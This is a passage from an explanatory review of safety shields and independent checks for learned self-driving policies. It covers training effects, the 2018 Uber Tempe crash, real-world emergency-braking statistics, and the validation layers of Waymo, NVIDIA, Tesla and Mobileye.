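Training a policy with the shield on, as it will be on the road, changes what the policy can learn. Suppose a car is close behind a slowing van and can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and only braking is safe. With a fallback shield, all three proposals end in braking and earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer braking. A neural network also carries over what it has learned elsewhere. Accelerating earns more reward on an open road, so the policy may well propose it behind the van too. The shield makes that proposal harmless, but the car could hit the van if someone removes the shield.

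*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. It notes that if the learning algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent proposed, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and the shield has to stay on after training.

One remedy is to credit the reward to the action the car actually carried out. The policy then learns that braking behind the van went well. But it never accelerates there, so the network's estimate for that action remains a guess. Masking has a similar weakness, because the policy never takes the forbidden actions.

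A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. If holding speed and accelerating each lose a point and braking loses none, training pushes the policy to propose braking itself. The reward for speed can outweigh a penalty that's too small, while a penalty that's too large may lead the policy to keep so far from other cars that it makes little progress.

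### Training with the most permissive filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training with a shield need not keep a policy from learning the best way to drive. Their theorem assumes that training starts in safe states and that the shield is perfect, meaning it changes an action only if that action could lead to a state from which no later actions can guarantee safety. Under these assumptions, a policy that is optimal with the shield, and keeps using it, performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule.

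The highest return achievable with the filter equals the highest return of any safe policy without it. The filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy gets the same return with or without it. Everything the system does under the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can get a higher return than the best safe policy.

The first half of the argument fails if the filter is too strict, because it may then block an action that the best safe policy would take. Most shields for traffic are this strict, including the cautious junction shield of Krasowski and colleagues. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that further training would have raised the low goal rate of that shield's agents to the level of the best safe driver.

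Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated robot with two driven wheels, not on a road vehicle. In one task the robot had to reach a goal among fixed pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot could then stop safely, much like the fail-safe plans of Pek and Althoff. With this filter, the robot had no safety violations during training in either task, across five random seeds. The trained policies earned as much reward as policies trained without a filter in the goal task, and more in the circling task.

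A second filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the robot was still safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. All the filtered policies kept their filters after training, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved without them. The theorem applies even to a policy that never stops proposing unsafe actions, since the filter replaces them.

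### What happened when the filter was removed

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did remove the filter. In their main experiment, which was also far from road driving, a point had to reach a goal in a square area with obstacles. A barrier function defined the safe velocities, and the filter replaced any unsafe velocity the policy proposed with the nearest safe one. They trained four policies, one for each combination of training with or without the filter and with or without a penalty for unsafe proposals. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

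| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone lost 60 percentage points when the researchers removed the filter. It also did clearly worse than the policy that had never had a filter, so training inside the filter had left it less able to avoid obstacles on its own.

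The penalty solved most of this problem. When tested without a filter, the two policies trained with the penalty performed within 0.8 points of each other, a gap that could easily be chance. The filter mainly made training faster and safer. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances to the motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty reached the goal in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty.

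The 51.4% is a weak baseline, however. That policy's direct penalty for hitting an obstacle was one point, while each step straight towards the goal earned up to 20. The penalty for unsafe proposals had a weight of 100. A heavier collision penalty might have closed part of the gap without any barrier function.

In the navigation test, removing the filter from Yang and colleagues' best policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a good reason to keep a filter where one is practical. They nevertheless conclude that their combined method makes a filter unnecessary after training. They also showed a humanoid robot avoiding obstacles and climbing stairs without one, and they argue that noisy sensors make filters hard to run on such robots.

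### The four combinations in driving

A full comparison needs two policies, one trained with the shield and one without, each tested with the shield on and off. The driving results in earlier sections cover only parts of this. Prebet and colleagues trained without a shield and tested the policy with the shield on and off, which isolates the shield's effect on a fixed policy. The Aachen junction tests and Hegde and Bouroche's merging tests compared agents trained and tested with a shield to agents trained and tested without one.

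A comparison of the second kind cannot show whether a policy depends on its shield. In the navigation test, it would have compared 98.8% with 51.4% and left out the 38.7% result, so training inside the filter would have looked like a clear success. The Aachen agents that never collided with both checks active may have learned to cross junctions safely or may have relied on the checks every time. On the road, the difference matters as soon as the shield fails, for instance because its sensor misses a vehicle.

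Adding a shield only after training has its own drawback, because the policy has never experienced the shield's corrections. This may partly explain why the car in Yu and colleagues' study often froze when a barrier corrected every action. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy unaware of its filter kept attempting the same unsafe action, so the system jerked back and forth between the policy's action and the filter's correction.

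Counting the shield's interventions gives some indication of how much the policy depends on it, without removing the shield. If the shield rejects fewer commands as training goes on, the policy is probably learning to stay safe by itself. A high count is harder to interpret, because a cautious shield also rejects many commands that would not have led to a crash, as it did with the gap follower on the small race car.

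## Emergency braking and independent checks on public roads

Researchers can rerun the same routes in a simulator with a shield switched off, but nobody can do this on public roads, and companies that run self-driving cars publish little about what their checks prevent. One of the few direct comparisons comes from a fatal crash in 2018. The company testing the car had switched off the automatic emergency braking fitted by the car's manufacturer, which later simulated what the system would have done.

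### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

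The Uber crash is relevant here because the car detected the pedestrian in good time but did not brake for her. It is not evidence about direct control, in which a single policy turns observations into steering and pedal commands. Uber's system was modular, with separate software to detect and classify objects, predict their paths and plan the car's motion.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
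|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
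| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then predicted a path from the object's type alone, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The simplest short-horizon forecasts extend an object's measured motion, regardless of its type. Such a forecast would probably have shown seconds earlier that she would cross the car's path, if the software had kept her earlier positions.

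When she was partly in the car's lane, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or braking that changed faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator at that point. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

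That worry was reasonable, because a car that often stops for no visible reason is likely to be rear-ended more often. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

After the second had passed, the software checked whether a collision was still avoidable within the same two limits. If so, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 17.4 m/s (63 km/h).

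Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in just under 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But braking could increase by only 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If the car had started to brake at once within its limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 15 m/s.

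Those limits would have mattered much less with an earlier warning. A car that builds up its braking this slowly needs about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction one second earlier would have left just enough room to stop.

The operator was the last fallback, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent such inattention. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

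### The factory system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with City Safety, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from two systems.

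After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, with different walking speeds and angles. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

City Safety would have started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Most of the benefit in the simulation therefore came from braking hard as soon as the danger was clear, rather than from detecting it earlier.

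The simulation is still a favourable test, because Volvo ran it on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly on a dark road where the pedestrian's bicycle had no side reflectors. The results also exceed the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, City Safety could prevent or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so slowing to less than 10 mph would have required a reduction of at least 33 mph. The 17 avoided collisions are good evidence that a working brake system would have helped, but the exact share of collisions it would have prevented is uncertain.

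When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and left City Safety on. Engineers from both companies had also agreed on rules for which system takes priority if both try to brake. Uber removed the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard even if a crash was unavoidable, and raised the limit on the rate of change in braking from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach its maximum permitted braking in 0.35 seconds. The software now kept an object's track when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

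Uber reported no rise in false alarms after these changes. But its cars now drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph before the crash. A car braking from 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so its software has more time to determine whether a hazard is real.

### A 49% reduction in rear-end crashes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is by far the most common short-horizon check on the road. The car measures its distance to whatever is ahead and the closing speed, and brakes if a collision is imminent. Researchers can compare millions of cars that have AEB with millions that don't, a scale of comparison that self-driving fleets don't offer.

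The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine carmakers' records of each car's safety equipment to police crash reports. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, the data covered 98 million vehicles of 168 models and about 21 million crashes in 16 states, and the analysis used about 2.1 million of those crashes.

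| Type of crash | Model years | Reduction with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2015–2023 | 49% |
| Rear-end | 2015–2017 | 46% |
| Rear-end | 2021–2023 | 52% |
| Single-vehicle frontal crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | Cars with pedestrian AEB | 9% |

The overall figure comes from WardsAuto, and the others come from *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, a summary by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership. Between model years, the remaining crashes fell from 54 to 48 for every 100 without the system, a drop of 11%.

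With so many crashes, chance cannot explain a reduction of about half. Bias is a more serious concern, because nobody assigned the systems to drivers at random. People who choose a car with extra safety equipment may also drive more carefully, and cars with AEB often have other aids. A larger sample does not remove these differences. Still, careful buyers alone are unlikely to account for a halving of one type of crash.

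The pedestrian figure is much lower, and MITRE describes it as PARTS's first statistically significant result for pedestrian AEB. A car ahead is large, has reflectors and lights, and usually moves in the same direction, whereas a pedestrian can step out from between parked cars with less than a second's notice, often in the dark. If someone appears 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car needs 14 m to stop if it brakes immediately at 8 m/s². With a delay of a tenth of a second, the car will hit them.

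Counting crashes also understates what pedestrian AEB achieves. If the car in this example braked after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would hit the pedestrian at about 7.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s. The police would still record a crash, but the pedestrian would be far more likely to survive. PARTS later studied injury crashes separately in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

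### From a distracted person to a learned policy

The 49% figure is the best evidence from public roads that a check of this kind prevents crashes, but it applies to human drivers. People often run into the car ahead because they look away or follow too closely, and a radar that monitors the road continuously is well suited to catching these mistakes. A learned policy observes the road many times a second and makes other mistakes, and its failures on Fail2Drive included driving into a wall with a picture of a road on it.

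The benefit of emergency braking depends on which kinds of crashes a policy has. If 40% of a driver's crashes are rear-end collisions with the car ahead, a system that halves them removes 20% of all the driver's crashes. The same system removes only 2% for a policy that keeps its distance well and has 4% of its crashes this way. In simulation, the best self-play policies caused very few avoidable collisions of any kind, but they had perfect information about the cars around them.

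AEB and human drivers also fail for largely unrelated reasons. For example, the radar still works when the driver glances at a phone. But if a learned policy and its check use the same cameras, both can miss the same object. This could make AEB less effective for a learned driver than for a person, even in the same type of crash.

A safety check can be stricter for a learned driver than for a human one. Carmakers set automatic emergency braking (AEB) to brake late because a human driver may be about to brake or steer, and will resent a system that keeps interfering. With a learned driver, annoyance isn't a concern, and the check can read the planned path instead of guessing what the driver intends. However, after an emergency stop, AEB can rely on the human driver to look around and drive on. A learned driver has to work out how to continue by itself, and the CARLA tests of AutoAgent0 showed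 that success depends heavily on this ability.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless taxis use the same basic arrangement as the path-based shields in earlier sections. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a large learned model combines camera, LiDAR and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A smaller version runs on board, and a separate validation layer verifies the paths.

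Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer "acts as a hard backstop". Waymo considers this layer essential for driving without a human. It also argues that when a network turns pixels directly into steering commands, its decisions are hard to understand.

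The validation layer is itself based on AI, unlike the small formula that Prebet and colleagues derived from a proof. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among the layer's techniques. A learned check may judge complicated scenes better than a formula, but someone has to establish how often it is wrong, a problem that a simple shield was meant to avoid.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the same part of the learned model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If the model misses a cyclist, both the path and some of the information used to check it could be wrong. The check may have other sources of information, since the car carries three types of sensor, but Waymo does not explain how the check uses them.

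Neither post gives the length of the look-ahead, the manoeuvre that replaces a rejected path, or the number of rejections per mile. They also include no results with the layer switched off, even from simulation, where this test would be safe.

Waymo has a commercial reason to stress these checks, because several competitors hope to catch up by relying on one large network. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told the news site Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a fair argument for having a check, but a learned check could hallucinate too.

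### Two systems side by side in a Mercedes

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two systems in parallel. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a conventional system adds what NVIDIA calls safety guardrails. The car has level 2 automation, which means it steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises.

NVIDIA's descriptions differ on what the learned part outputs. At the launch of the Alpamayo driving model, chief executive Jensen Huang said it was trained "from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), which sounds like direct control. But the company's safety report describes end-to-end systems as models that take in sensor data and produce trajectories (paths with timing). The report is probably closer to how the software works, because remarks on stage are an unreliable source for what a model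 outputs, and a separate system can check a path more easily than a steering angle.

According to NVIDIA's product description, the conventional side has its own perception and planning, certified to safety standards. In a June 2026 account of its robotaxi software, NVIDIA also lists rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane departure warning. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Huang included a "policy and safety evaluator" in his list of the parts. The name suggests that it judges the network's proposals, but the company has not said what it measures.

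The main unknown is what happens when the two systems' outputs conflict. The conventional system might replace the network's path with its own, or it might only brake when a collision is close. Braking alone makes a car stop behind obstacles. A second planner could steer around them, but control might also switch back and forth between the two planners. Uber and Volvo had a simpler version of this problem when their brake module could not prioritize between two commands.

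The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and NVIDIA points out that the car's collision-avoidance features contributed to the score. The rating is useful evidence about those features, but it does not measure how often the end-to-end network would crash without them.

### Tesla's single network

Tesla has gone furthest in public towards using one network for the whole driving task. The early 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software described a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. The notes did not specify whether the network output a path or pedal and steering commands, or whether any separate software could reject that output. A human driver had to supervise that version and could override it at any time.

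The label "end-to-end" doesn't identify which of the designs in earlier sections a car uses. UniAD and VAD are also end-to-end networks, and both rely on a conventional controller with six PID gains to drive in CARLA.

### RSS around a learned planner

Mobileye uses its RSS safe-distance rules to limit what its learned planning software may do. In a presentation to investors, Mobileye described training this software by self-play in simulators that can produce a billion hours of driving overnight. The company's public descriptions do not specify whether the software outputs a path, a speed or a choice of manoeuvre.

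Mobileye says that its target for accidents caused by the planner is zero and that RSS guarantees it. Like the RSS proof, the guarantee holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits, and it covers only accidents for which the planner would be to blame.

Mobileye uses the example of a street lined with parked cars to show why the limits have to be a compromise. A child on a fast electric bike could come out from between any two of the cars. With braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second, a car can drive at up to 6 m/s (22 km/h) if it must be able to stop within 6 m. If the child could appear only 2 m ahead, the maximum speed drops to 2.7 m/s (10 km/h), which is slower than any human driver goes on such a street.

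The company treats perception errors separately, because keeping a safe distance doesn't help if the car has not detected the obstacle. To reduce these errors, it runs one system on cameras and another on radar and LiDAR. If each system misses one critical object in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. But if a tenth of each system's misses share a cause, such as heavy spray from a lorry, both will miss at least one object in 10,000, or 100 times as many. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how independent the errors are, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

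Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), two of the researchers who devised RSS, added a statistical requirement in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. They ask that a self-driving system go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and that its maker also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. They argue that matching the human average is not enough, because that average includes drunk drivers and people who text at the wheel.

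In March 2026, the outside certification company TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, according to Mobileye (2026). The recommendation covers level 4 vehicles, which drive without human supervision under defined conditions. This approval is useful, but it doesn't provide a crash rate or show how often RSS changes the planner's choice.

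### What a fleet's crash rate can reveal

The best-known fleet result comes from Waymo, which reported in December 2025, after "well over 100 million" miles without a human driver, that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. By August 2026 the total distance had passed 200 million miles, but Waymo did not give a new crash figure with it. Serious injuries are hard to overlook or dispute, so underreporting affects this count less than it would a count of all contacts. But crashes with serious injuries are a small share of all crashes, which makes the ratio uncertain.

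The post does not give the crash counts or explain how Waymo calculated the human rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fleet had three such crashes and human drivers would have had 30 over the same distance. That is a tenfold reduction, but with only three fleet crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about threefold and almost fiftyfold. Even a threefold reduction would be a large improvement, if the human drivers faced similar roads, speeds and weather.

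But we cannot tell from this figure how much the validation layer contributes, because the layer ran on every one of those miles and there is no fleet without it to compare. Suppose a fleet crashes once every 10 million miles. Its policy alone might crash once every million miles, with the check preventing 90% of those crashes, or once every 9 million miles, with the check preventing only 10%. Removing the check would make crashes ten times as frequent in the first case, but only about 11% more frequent in the second.

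Comparing a company that has a safety check with one that doesn't does not isolate the check's effect, because the companies also differ in sensors, maps, training data and cities, and any of these could matter more. Comparing a fleet before and after a company adds a check is a little better, but companies also update their software often and move into new areas at the same time. Uber changed its software, operator training, top speed and route between the Tempe crash and its return to the road, so a better record afterwards would not have shown which change was responsible.

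Human supervision makes the figures even harder to interpret. In a level 2 car, the driver prevents some crashes that the software would have caused, but may cause others by taking over badly or paying too little attention, as in Tempe. The crash rate for such cars measures the software, its checks and the driver together, so it is not comparable with the rate for Waymo's cars, which have no driver to step in.

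A company could measure the effect of its check by repeating Volvo's analysis of the Tempe crash for every intervention. For each path the check rejected, it would simulate the car following that path in the same traffic, then count how many runs end in a collision. It would also have to count the problems that interventions caused, such as a rear-end collision after the car braked unnecessarily. The simulated traffic would have to react to the car, unlike traffic in a replayed recording. Waymo already tests its software in simulations with reactive traffic and drives millions of miles a week, so it should have the tools and data to do this.
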